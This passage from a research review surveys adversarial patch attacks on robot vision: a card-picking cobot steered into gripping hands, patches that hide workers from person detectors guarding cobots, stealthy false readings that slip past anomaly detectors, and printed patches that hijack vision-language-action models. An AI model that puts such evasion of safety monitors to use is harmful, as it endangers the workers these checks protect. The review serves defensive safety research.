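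Their simulator discarded detections at random at the measured rate. This treats the frames as independent, so long runs of misses may be rarer in the simulation than on a road. That can hardly have mattered for some of the attacks. With one patch, for example, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 miles an hour. But the card trials suggest that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong.

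### Why the frames of a still scene agree

Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe, illustrates this with errors in measuring an oncoming car's position. Errors caused by rain can count as separate events, but an error caused by the way the car's surface reflects light returns in every frame, because the surface is still there. A printed patch causes errors of this second kind.

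A safety calculation that treats missed detections as independent can be badly wrong if they share a cause. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, with five more misses leading to a crash. If the detector missed the car independently in one frame out of ten, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. If something on the car's surface causes the misses, the first makes the other 13 likely, and all 14 take less than half a second at 30 frames a second. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated driving behind another vehicle and found that the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the detection rate did. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only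 until the rate reached about 75%.

In the card cell, when a visitor holds the card still, the pattern, lamp, angle and background stay the same from frame to frame, and only camera noise and a slight tremor of the hand vary. Twenty frames of such a scene are therefore closer to one test repeated than to 20 independent tests. In the extreme case, a patch might work in every frame for a quarter of all combinations of card, hand and angle, and in no frame for the rest. Its average success rate per frame and its chance of lasting two seconds would then both be 25%. If the frames were independent, its chance of lasting two seconds would be one in a trillion. The trial results are close to this extreme, but 5 successes in 20 can't establish it.

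The control loop makes the frames even more alike. While the arm follows the card, the camera on the gripper moves too, and each new viewpoint is another chance for the patch to fail. Once the detected position settles, the follow commands stop and the camera stops moving, so the detector receives nearly the same picture until the count runs out. The two-second rule is a sensible test of whether a card is moving, which is presumably what it was designed for, but a poor test of whether the detector is right.

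Jia and colleagues also knew the rule and designed the patch around it, aiming for a false position that stayed fixed between frames. Research on tracking shows how much such knowledge can help an attacker. Jia, Lu and colleagues found that an attacker could shift an object's box slightly instead of erasing the object for 60 frames. The tracker then estimated a false speed for the object and moved its predicted position away from the real one. On recorded driving videos, three manipulated frames were enough in nearly 100% of cases, compared with at most 25% for attacks that ignored the tracker. The card picker's program, as described, does not estimate speed, so this shortcut would not work on it.

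Wang and colleagues likewise redesigned the stop-sign attack around the car's braking distance, and the rate of violations rose by around 70%. Neither result explains in general which errors cause failures in a system with a control loop, and *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research on why some attacks on a model don't make the system fail. One difference between the two machines seems important, though. The card picker makes one decision and doesn't check again, whereas the car keeps checking for the sign until it has stopped or passed it, so a few frames with correct detections can undo the attack.

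### A correct box and a missed card

Jia and colleagues observed that the gripper sometimes failed to pick up a patched card even though the detector had drawn the box in the right place. They suggest that the patch made the predictions very unstable and that communication between the camera and the gripper added a delay. The predicted centre kept changing, and the information was too unsteady to produce a command.

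If so, the gripper never closed in some of these failures. A frame with a correct box may sit between two frames with wrong ones, and the count restarts each time. Someone checking the video frame by frame sees a correct detection, while the program registers a card that keeps moving. This stops the work without harming the hand.

The delay matters more while the arm is moving, because a command to follow the card relies on a picture taken from a position the camera has since left. Jia and colleagues do not report how long the delay is, but *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (Rosenberger, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that takes objects from people, using the same camera model and the same type of detector. That robot needed about 0.06 seconds to process an image and about 0.2 seconds before it could start a handover. At an assumed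 speed of 10 centimetres a second, an arm moves 2 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, nearly a quarter of the length of a business card.

With an unmarked card, errors of this size shrink as the arm approaches, because each new picture corrects the last command. An unstable detection undermines that correction, since the arm receives a new target position before it reaches the previous one. If the coordinates really stay constant for two seconds, the delay no longer causes an error. The delay can therefore explain why an arm moves back and forth without gripping, but it explains less well why a gripper closes beside a card that is detected steadily and correctly. Jia and colleagues do not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

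### False readings that look normal

Control engineers have studied a more general form of this problem, in which an attacker falsifies a system's readings so consistently that no alarm goes off. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) analyses a controller that uses camera images as well as ordinary sensors, with an anomaly detector, a program that checks the readings for anything unusual. The paper calls an attack strictly stealthy if no anomaly detector can do better than a random guess. This happens exactly when the readings under attack follow the same probability distribution as normal readings.

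Their attacker achieves something close to this by presenting the controller with a false state of the machine. If x is the true state and s an offset, the attacker supplies the images and sensor readings that would belong to

e = x - s

The controller steers e to its target, and all the readings look normal, but as the offset grows, the true state drifts away. In a lane-keeping car, the attacker would shift each camera image slightly further sideways than the last. The controller would keep the shifted lane centred while the car left the real one.

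They found that the damage depends on how fast the machine's state would diverge without control. They also found that a good controller makes the attack easier to hide, because a system that settles quickly after a disturbance also brings the false state back to normal quickly. Good control in ordinary operation therefore doesn't protect against false images and may help conceal them.

The card picker's comparison of coordinates is a very simple anomaly detector. It accepts a steady position and treats any other as movement. Visitors may hold a card anywhere in view, so even a more sophisticated test of the coordinates could hardly tell a steady false detection of a card on the fingers from a real card held a few centimetres away.

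The theory does not fully apply here. Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the machine's full dynamics and can replace images and sensor readings inside the system, which a sticker cannot do. They also expect most anomaly detectors to catch a patch that simply causes as much disruption as possible. The untargeted card patch, with its jumping predictions, might well be such a patch, but the targeted patch at its best would not be. A robot arm also stays where it is when commands stop, so a false offset causes one misplaced grip and does not grow.

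An attacker has to falsify more data when several sources measure the same thing. In the card cell, only the camera locates the card, so falsifying that one source was enough. *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, 2023), a later dissertation, describes an attack on a simulated drone that uses a camera to find its landing marker on a ground vehicle. That attack had to change both the marker's image and the drone's sensor data so that the two agreed.

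The experiment ignored the tool camera's depth data. Checking detections against that data might have ruled out a false card on a distant background. It would have helped less with the hand, since fingers are about as far from the camera as the card they hold.

### What the arm's safety functions could have caught

The arm had all 14 safety functions, but the gripper could still reach a hand, and the five functions that Jia and colleagues name show why. An emergency stop works only when somebody presses the button. A safeguard stop needs a signal from an outside device, such as a light curtain or a scanner, and the description of the cell mentions none. Limits on joint position and joint speed keep the arm out of forbidden areas and below a set speed, but a hand holding a card is in a permitted area, and the arm approaches it at normal speed.

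The limit on power and force should protect a person during contact, but it covers a pinch less well than a collision. If the arm pushes a hand aside, the hand pushes back, and the arm can register the load. When two gripper fingers close on a hand, their forces largely cancel out, so little reaches the arm's joints. The force of a pinch therefore depends mainly on the gripper's own settings, which Jia and colleagues do not report.

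They also do not report contact force, pressure, or any injury. The trials therefore support only part of their claim that the safety functions are insufficient against deliberate attacks. The functions did not prevent contact with the hand, but it is unknown whether they, or a weak gripper, kept that contact below a harmful level. An accidental detection error that lasted two seconds would also get past these functions, but a deliberate attack makes such errors frequent and directs them at the hand.

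### A filter for hands

Jia and colleagues concede that their attack may work less well against other defences, such as a filter that stops the gripper from closing where it detects a hand. They add that such a filter helps only in work that involves human hands. This is a fair point about factories in general, where the filter would not protect a fragile part or a neighbouring machine, but it is a weak objection for a robot that takes cards from people, because the hand is what most needs protection.

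The handover robot that Rosenberger and colleagues published two years before the card attack already had such a filter. One neural network marks pixels that belong to a person's body, and a second, trained separately, marks hands and fingers. The robot discards any grasp point on a marked pixel or within five pixels of one. Neither network is fully accurate, so the designers run both so that one can mark pixels the other misses. The hand network classified 98.6% of pixels correctly on its validation images. The robot took the object in 81.9% of 520 handover trials with 13 objects.

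This filter would probably block many of the grips that reached a hand in the targeted card patch attack. The attacker would then need a pattern that moves the detected card and also keeps two more networks from detecting the fingers around it, and Jia and colleagues found it hard to achieve two aims with one patch. Nobody seems to have tried this combination. Rosenberger and colleagues assumed a cooperative partner and did not test patches, so their results cover only ordinary errors. A white-box attacker could include the hand networks when computing the patch. The filter would also not stop the untargeted attack, which can succeed without the robot gripping a hand.

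A policy that keeps a robot away from hands would fail for a card picker, because the robot would avoid every card that somebody held out. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy. It uses a hand-finding network to set the grasp score of every pixel on a hand to zero, and it also lowers the scores of nearby objects. With the better of two versions, the cobot turned away from its target when a hand came close, and returned when the hand withdrew, in 92% of 25 runs. This suits a robot that picks parts from a table beside a worker.

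The filter's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Rosenberger and colleagues also stop using the object detector once the arm starts moving, but they keep updating the hand and body masks, so the grasp point can still change if the fingers move. In the card cell, a hand filter that ran only alongside the card detector would shut off with it, just before the gripper closed. Even a filter that keeps running has a gap at the end of the reach, because the camera model used in both robots has a blind spot within about 10 centimetres. Rosenberger and colleagues slow the arm considerably over the last 7 centimetres, which gives the person time to react.

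## Hiding a person from the camera that slows or stops the robot

In the card cell, a false detection sent the gripper to the wrong place. Other cells use a learned detector to find people, and slow or stop the robot when somebody comes close. If a patch hides a person from that detector, the arm continues its usual movements at normal speed, even with someone close by.

### Three cells with a learned person detector

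Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025), in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, guarded a UR16e arm with a camera and YOLOv8n, a small detector from the same family as the card picker's. The robot stops when the detector finds a person in the middle half of the picture's width, and slows down when it finds one in the quarter on either side. A detection counts only if its confidence exceeds 0.65. After three seconds without a detection, the robot returns to normal speed.

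The strips are regions of the picture, so the fence does not measure the distance between a person and the arm. In the test, nobody tried to fool the detector. The arm moved back and forth between two points while one person spent ten seconds at the side, ten in the middle and ten at the side again. The robot responded about 33 milliseconds after detection, and the system's collision avoidance rate was 98%. Pippera Badguna and colleagues do not report how many encounters this percentage covers or what happened in the other 2%.

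PROTECT is a prototype from two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the robot arm runs at full speed in one zone, slows down when a person enters a second and stops when a person enters a third. It does not slow down for automated guided vehicles, which are driverless factory carts. Conventional motion detection, which uses no AI, adds a second layer to catch people who are concealed or whose appearance the detector does not recognise, such as people in protective gear.

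Fraunhofer IKS does not explain how the system combines the two layers, so it is unclear whether the second would defeat a patch. A walking person still changes the picture, even with a printed pattern, so the motion detector should register something. But guided vehicles move too, and the robot is supposed to ignore them. If the learned detector decides which movements to ignore, a patch that made a person look like a vehicle could cancel the warning. A motion detector may also stop detecting a worker who stands still.

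*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system in which a depth camera, mounted 3.45 metres above the floor, faces down on a small UR3 arm. A detector trained on views from above finds people's heads. The robot halves its speed when somebody comes within 1.55 metres of its base and stops at 0.8 metres. In a 900-frame test video, also without an attack, the system correctly identified 91.5% of the cases in which a person was in the stop zone.

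None of the three systems has a reported safety rating. Pippera Badguna and colleagues do not mention one for the virtual fence, and Fraunhofer IKS calls the safety of AI components an open issue and is asking certification authorities for feedback. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues worked out that their arm needed protection at Performance Level c, the middle of a five-step reliability scale, but their experiments measured accuracy and reaction time, not whether the system reached that level. In the Fraunhofer IKS white paper *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) write that technical and legislative obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

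### The protective distance

For the protective distance in speed and separation monitoring, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, so the person's travel covers both the reaction time and the stopping time. The robot moves at full speed during the reaction time and then brakes. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and an arm moving towards them at 1.0 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the terms might look like this:

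| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel while the system reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor registers them | part of 0.20 m |
| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | rest of 0.20 m |
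| S_p | Protective distance | 1.09 m |

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues swap the labels Z_d and Z_r, which does not affect the sum. The usual figure for walking speed is 1.6 metres a second. Kurzidem and colleagues also allow 2.0 metres a second for arms and legs, which would raise the distance in the example to 1.25 metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* writes the whole formula in terms of speeds and times, and takes the robot's average speed while braking as half its initial speed, which gives the same 0.15 metres.

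Every term in the formula assumes that the sensor finds the person. The reaction time covers the delay between a person becoming detectable and the robot starting to brake, and engineers have to set it cautiously. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that it must include the software's worst-case running time and account for hardware faults. But a detector can run on time and without faults and still miss the person. The formula has no separate term for such a miss, and a patch in effect lengthens the reaction time for as long as it hides the person.

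Suppose that the detector misses the person for half a second after they cross the 1.09-metre line. During that time, the person and the arm together cover

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 m

This is more than the entire protective distance, so the person and the arm meet before the detector finds anybody. At a combined speed of 2.6 metres a second, they meet after 0.42 seconds. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react, so if the detection comes more than 0.32 seconds late, the arm has not begun to brake when they meet. For the arm to stop in time, the delay would have to stay below 0.08 seconds, or about two frames at 30 frames a second, and even that assumes that the whole 0.2 metres of allowances is available to absorb it.

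These figures describe the worst case, in which the arm moves straight towards the person, though it often moves sideways or away. But some installations have less margin than the formula suggests. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues calculated a distance of 0.8 metres for a robot speed of 0.5 metres a second, with no allowances, but they measured it from the robot's base. At full stretch, the gripper is only 137 millimetres inside that distance, and a walking person covers the gap in 86 milliseconds. They point out that this is longer than the robot's reaction time of 28 milliseconds, but the robot then needs another 400 milliseconds to stop. In their tests the arm never stretched fully, which left more room.

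### The first patch to hide people

Early attacks on detectors concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and posture, so a patch that hides them has to work despite those differences. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) believed they were the first to attempt this, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Their patch, about 40 centimetres square, was designed for an intruder to hold in front of the body while passing a surveillance camera.

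They computed the patch against YOLOv2, an older detector, and pasted it digitally onto the people in a set of test photographs. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 26.46% of them. With a patch of random noise in the same place, it found 87.14%, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the body. The comparison counts only people whom the same detector had found in the unaltered photographs, so the score without a patch is exactly 100%.

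That patch lowered the object score. A version that lowered only the score for "person" was much weaker and left 77.58% of people detected. Attacks on the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One pattern that lowered both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. An adult-sized box with that label might attract attention in a surveillance system, but the virtual fence accepts a box only if "person" is its highest-scoring class, so it would discard this one and continue operating as normal.

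Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They write that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but give no success rate. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that when a patch lowers only the confidence score, the other parts of the detector can compensate. Their method also shifts the boxes and disrupts the filter that removes duplicates. A shifted box may be harmless if the robot only checks whether a person is present, but it could matter in the virtual fence, where moving the box from the middle of the picture to the side turns a stop into a slowdown.

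### A small print on a picture of a person

Thys and colleagues did not determine how often a printed patch works, or under which conditions. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) set up a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket, a few other objects and a picture of a person, and varied one condition at a time. They printed the patches on ordinary paper and tested two kinds, one that can be placed anywhere in the scene and one that must overlap the object it hides.

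An overlapping patch 7 centimetres square lowered YOLOv5's average confidence in the person from 0.704 to 0.192 (standard deviation 0.168). The effect therefore varied considerably from frame to frame. YOLOv5 no longer detected the cup or the bottle at all.

The patch was much less effective at an angle. Turning it 60 degrees away from the camera brought the detection confidence for the person back to about 0.6 in three of the four directions. Rotating it by 30 degrees in its own plane, as happens when the wearer leans over a workbench, raised the confidence to about 0.5 in either direction. For the person, this rotation weakened the patch more than any other 30-degree turn tested, although Schack and colleagues describe their overlapping patch as fairly stable under it. Their description does fit the results for the bottle and the cup.

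At the common threshold of 0.5, the detector would usually find the person again at 60 degrees. The virtual fence uses a threshold of 0.65, and every average confidence score that Schack and colleagues report for the patched person, at any angle, is below that. This comparison cannot predict how the fence would perform, because the two systems use different detectors and a picture of a person differs from a real worker. It does show that a high threshold prevents needless stops but also makes it easier for a patch to hide someone, since the patch doesn't have to lower the score as far.

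Lighting affected the patches in ways that the digital simulations did not reproduce. With the camera's exposure fixed, brighter light washed out parts of the image, and the patch that can lie anywhere in the scene lost its effect. Dimmer light made little difference. The same patch also failed under coloured light with hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour circle, roughly blue to violet. In one comparison, simulating the light made the attack look much stronger than it was. The detector's mean average precision was 0.14 with the closest digital imitation of a coloured lamp, but 0.4 under the real lamp.

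The brightest setting was 61 lux, far below the light in most workshops. A camera with automatic exposure would adapt to brighter light, so these results do not mean that ordinary factory lighting stops a patch from working. A lamp or a sunlit window might do so if it overexposes part of the picture.

### Cardboard people and a screen

A picture among household objects is only a rough substitute for a person standing in a room. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of the cut-outs. The cut-outs removed the small changes in how a real person stands, and the screen let the researchers swap patches without moving anything. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above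 and below.

Their patches use larger areas of uniform colour, because fine detail blurs when the camera is far away. In digital tests against YOLOv2, the better of two versions reduced average precision from 100% to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 92.23% for random noise. In front of the camera, the new patches also outperformed the Thys patch at most distances and angles.

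The effect generally weakened with distance, but with large jumps in both directions, which Bagley and colleagues attribute to factors such as the imaging process and ambient light. The results only roughly matched their expectation that the patches would work best when viewed straight on and weaken towards the sides, and some patches still worked at extreme angles.

The paper reports "partial success" for the patches with real people who moved, turned and stretched, but according to a caption, they failed in most cases where the body was shifted or turned. Bagley and colleagues also tried patches on detectors the patches had not been designed for, but the physical results were too weak to report. A screen gives off its own light and avoids the losses of printing, so patches on paper or cloth could well do worse.

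In digital tests on other detectors, the same patches cut the average precision of YOLOv5n, the smallest detector in its series, to about 27 to 34%, while YOLOv5x, the largest, stayed at about 78%. This is a warning for small robot cells, because embedded computers often run small models for speed. The virtual fence uses the "n" version of a later series, on which nobody has tested these patches.

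### Walking speed and close range

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the physical test most like an approach to a robot. The researchers fixed a patch printed on A4 paper to a person's chest and filmed from a car that approached at about 7 kilometres an hour (1.9 metres a second) until it touched the person. That speed is not far from the 2.6 metres a second at which the person and the arm approach each other in the worked example. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank, but completely failed to detect them when it carried the patch.

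The blank sheet is a useful control because it shows that paper on the chest was not enough by itself. But the researchers tested what they call a simple physical attack, with one pedestrian, and they concede that the background, light and positions may have differed slightly between recordings. They also concentrated on close range, arguing that failing to detect a person at a distance is unlikely to cause much danger.

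A patch on a person tends to work better up close, where it fills more of the picture, whereas the printed stop signs that Wang and colleagues tested worked best from far away. People in a robot cell are usually close to the arm, but the patch's effect depends on their distance from the camera, which can be very different. A camera high on a wall may be 5 metres from somebody whose hand is next to the gripper.

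The camera's position may matter even more. In Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system, the camera points straight down and the software detects heads, so a pattern on someone's chest would hardly be in view. None of the patches described here was tested from that angle. A designer could choose an overhead camera partly for this reason, but an attacker could still put a pattern on a helmet or the floor. Nobody seems to have tested such a pattern against a cell like this.

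### A digital attack with workplace safety in mind

Some of the research on hiding people comes from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), two of whom work there, developed an attack on video detectors in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*. Their paper opens by discussing systems that monitor machines and workplaces and locate workers before an accident happens.

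The intruder adds the same faint digital perturbation, mostly in the background, to every frame of a video, so nobody has to wear a patch. The method assumes a fixed camera, and safety cameras are often fixed.

Jacob and colleagues tested it on public surveillance footage, none of it from a workplace. The footage included people walking outdoors, the inside of a university building and a street crossing in Michigan. On the outdoor footage, the number of boxes the detector returned fell to 6% of the original on average, and at the crossing to 19%. They computed each pattern from the frames of a clip. An intruder attacking a live camera would need a pattern that also works on future frames, which should be easier where the background never changes.

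### From a missed person to a moving arm

No published study seems to have tested a hiding patch on a complete cobot safety system, from the camera to the robot's brakes. Some researchers have measured how patches affect detectors, and others have measured how quickly robots stop once a detector has found someone. The conclusion that a person with a patch would reach a moving arm is inferred from these two sets of results.

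Some tests on simulated cars continue through to stopping. *AdROD* (2026) describes one in which a car has to stop at a sign with a patch on it. Without a defence, the results got rapidly worse as the car's speed increased, and speed mattered more than how often the car processed an image. The protective-distance formula suggests that speed also matters for a robot, since a faster arm moves farther during each missed frame. Unlike a stop sign, though, a person walks, turns and bends.

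How long a patch has to work depends on each system's rules. The virtual fence lets the robot speed up again only after three seconds without a detection, so detecting the person in a single frame during that time should keep the robot slow or stopped. At an assumed 30 frames a second, the patch would have to hide the person for 90 frames in a row. If it hid the person in 95% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of this would be about 1%.

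Those three seconds protect only a person the detector has already found, because they delay speeding up without making the fence quicker to slow down. A person hidden from the moment they enter the picture never triggers the slowdown. In the worked example, if detection fails for the first 0.32 seconds, or about ten frames, the arm has not begun to brake. The same patch would cause ten misses in a row 60% of the time.

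Successive frames of the still card were far from independent. A walking person changes the angle, the folds in their clothing and the light on the pattern, so the frames probably agree less. Bagley and colleagues had trouble with moving people, which supports this. But a worker who stands at a bench with the pattern facing the camera is much like the card, and may stay hidden until they turn.

A tracker could help for a short time. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system uses one to predict where a person is when the detector loses them, but the tracker needs a first detection. An arm with force limiting might still stop on contact. This helps less at higher speeds, and separation is usually monitored so that the arm can move faster than would be safe if it hit someone.

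### Who would wear the patch

In most of this research, the attacker wears the patch. Thys and colleagues had intruders in mind, and Bagley and colleagues assume that the wearer wants to evade surveillance. In a robot cell, the wearer is the one who gets hurt, so the usual threat model has to change: either the attacker has a different motive, or someone else wears the patch.

A worker might wear a patch to keep the robot from slowing down so often, much as people tape over a sensor that gets in their way. This worker need not be hostile and may have access to the cell's computer. A saboteur would need somebody else to wear the pattern, perhaps on a work shirt, a safety vest or a visitor's bib. The pattern could also be on a carried object. Kurzidem and colleagues expect workers in their cell to carry objects such as toolboxes, and a box held in front of the chest covers about the same area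 as the patches in the experiments. Even a poster might be enough, although Schack and colleagues found that a patch beside its target works only within a limited distance.

The pattern in this attack only has to prevent a detection, which is less demanding than creating a false position, as the marked card must. But the attacker needs more access to people, because the pattern has to reach the right person. It also has to face the camera and stay effective while that person moves. Bagley and colleagues' evidence suggests that an attacker who does not know which detector the cell uses should expect little success.

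Clothing can confuse a detector even when nobody intends harm. A shop-bought print is very unlikely to work as well as a computed patch, but it doesn't have to in order to confuse a detector. Researchers use random patterns as controls, covering part of the body with something busy, and their results give a rough idea of the effect. In Thys and colleagues' digital test, noise alone hid about one person in eight. In Bagley and colleagues' digital test, it lowered the average precision of one newer detector, DETR, to 77.68%.

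Accidental errors are also likely to repeat, because someone who wears the same jacket or protective suit every day presents the same problem to the detector on every shift. Fraunhofer IKS gives unfamiliar appearance and protective gear as reasons for PROTECT's motion detector, but publishes no figures on how often people with either go undetected. A detector that scores well on a general set of photographs could still repeatedly miss one employee.

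### A false person and a stopped robot

The opposite error, detecting a person who isn't there, is easier to cause because it may not need a computed pattern. YOLOv5 assigned a confidence of 0.704 to the picture of a person in Schack and colleagues' scene, and Bagley and colleagues used cardboard cutouts of celebrities because detectors mistake them for people. A life-sized poster in the middle of the virtual fence's view might therefore stop the robot until somebody took the poster down. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a cobot cell. An overhead camera that searches for heads would be harder to fool with a poster, and a depth camera could reveal that the poster is flat.

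A false person that appears only now and then could be more troublesome, since staff may not find the cause. The robot presumably holds its last command until the virtual fence's three seconds have passed. If so, one false detection every three seconds is enough to keep it from returning to normal speed, slowing production.

In the fence experiment, the robot completed six cycles in 60 seconds when nobody was present. When it was set to stop for any detection, a 30-second visit lengthened the job to about 97 seconds. With separate zones for slowing and stopping, but without the program that smooths changes of speed, the job took 90 seconds. A false person would cause the same delay as a real one for as long as it stayed in the picture.

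Stopping is the safe response to uncertainty, so a false stop injures nobody directly. But false stops can reduce safety if people start to work around them. An operator whose robot keeps halting for no visible reason may raise the confidence threshold or shrink the stop zone, and both changes make the system more likely to miss a real person. An attacker who wanted to hide somebody later might cause repeated false stops first, though this is speculation and no known case has followed that pattern.

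## Printed patches against robots driven by vision-language-action models

The card picker and the virtual fence both rely on a detector, whose boxes an engineer can display on a screen and check with a program. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", directly to robot actions. It outputs no boxes to check, so a printed patch can change how the arm moves without producing a visible false detection.

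### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides OpenVLA, a public model that much of this research attacks, into four parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors called tokens, each describing one small region. A projector converts these tokens into the language model's format. The language model processes them together with the words of the instruction, and an action head turns the result into a command, typically seven numbers covering the change in the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it opens or closes.

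A VLA turns an input image of about 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) into a command of seven numbers, and produces nothing in between that a simple program could compare with the real scene. The card picker's program could at least discard uncertain detections and wait for the coordinates to settle. With a VLA, the arm's controller can check whether a command stays within the arm's limits, but not whether it is related to the bread.

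VLAs also work in a closed loop, which means that each action changes what the camera sees next. In symbols,

a_t = f(x_t, l) and s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the image at step t, l is the instruction and a_t is the action that the model f chooses. T describes how that action changes the state s of the robot and the scene. The next image shows the new state, so a wrong action also changes the input the model uses to choose its next action.

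This can make an error grow or shrink. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that their patch had less effect on short, tightly constrained tasks, where the robot could correct small deviations before the end. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested printed stop signs.) A VLA keeps receiving new images, unlike the card picker, which stopped checking once it had decided to grip. But a printed patch stays in the scene, so it can disturb the corrections too.

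### The first patches against OpenVLA

Research on these patches goes back to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), by Taowen Wang and colleagues. Some of their patches push the robot's actions away from the correct ones, and others steer the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) repeated two of the 2025 attacks in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tasks for robot arms. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 23.2% of attempts. It failed in 97.9% with one patch and 98.8% with the other.

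Later researchers criticized the attacks' requirements more than their results. Lu and colleagues point out that the 2025 attacks assume white-box access to the victim's model. Wang and colleagues add that the attacks use images from the entire task, which an attacker could rarely obtain in advance. The patterns may also have been too closely fitted to one robot. Lu and colleagues observed that one pattern came to resemble the robot's gripper, and they argue that such a pattern transfers poorly to other models.

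### Where the attention goes

Language models and VLAs combine information through a mechanism called attention. For each action token, from which the model works out part of the movement, it calculates how heavily to weight each region of the picture. The standard formula is

output = softmax(Q K^T / √d) V

Q has one row for each action token, and K has one for each region of the image. Multiplying them gives a score for every pair of token and region, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns each action token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then uses these weights to average the rows of V, which hold the information from each region.

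Because the attention weights add up to one, any weight that goes to the patch comes from the rest of the image. Suppose the gripper and the object to be grasped normally receive 60% of an action token's attention. If a patch elsewhere takes 80% and the other regions shrink in proportion, the gripper and the object are left with 12%. The arm still receives a command, but the command is based mostly on the patch.

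Yin and Zhang computed a patch that draws the model's attention to itself, which they call attention hijacking. They also designed the patch to make the image's features differ from those of the clean scene and to weaken the match between image and instruction. In a simulated run, the model's attention concentrated on the patch at the first step and stayed there. The arm then stood still or moved away from its task.

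To test this explanation, they computed one patch only to attract attention and another only to disturb the features and the match with the instruction. The first caused many more failures. This is reasonable evidence that attention matters, but not that the attack depends on it, because an earlier attack called EDPA also made OpenVLA fail every time without targeting attention.

The two attacks differ more on other models. On OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved training, the attention patch caused failure in 97.7% of attempts and EDPA in 64.8%. On π0, which generates actions differently, the rates were 62.6% and 46.1%. Wang and colleagues, whose patch also shifts attention, more cautiously treat the shift as a convenient measure rather than a causal explanation of the model's decision.

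### Two thousand trials on a tabletop arm

Yin and Zhang then printed their patch and tested it on a PiPER, a tabletop arm with a two-fingered gripper, a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They ran 100 trials for each combination of five tasks and four conditions, 2,000 in total. Between trials, they varied the position of the target, the distracting objects and the view. The patches were squares with sides of 5 to 20 centimetres. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task.

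| Task | No patch | Patch | Patch, earlier defence | Patch, protective fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 28 | 50 | 76 |
| Open a drawer | 75 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Sort a cube | 70 | 24 | 43 | 66 |
| Pour a liquid | 68 | 24 | 36 | 64 |
| Stack a cube | 66 | 14 | 29 | 61 |
| Average | 71.6 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 67.4 |

Each average rests on 500 trials, a large number for this field. The fall from 71.6% to 23.0% is too large to be due to chance. The remaining gap between 71.6% and 67.4% could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -1.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

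The printed patch was less effective than the simulated one, which left OpenVLA with no successes. Yin and Zhang do not name the model that controlled the real arm, so it may not have been OpenVLA. They also do not make clear how many images the model received. They describe two cameras but later attribute some failures to the limits of a single view.

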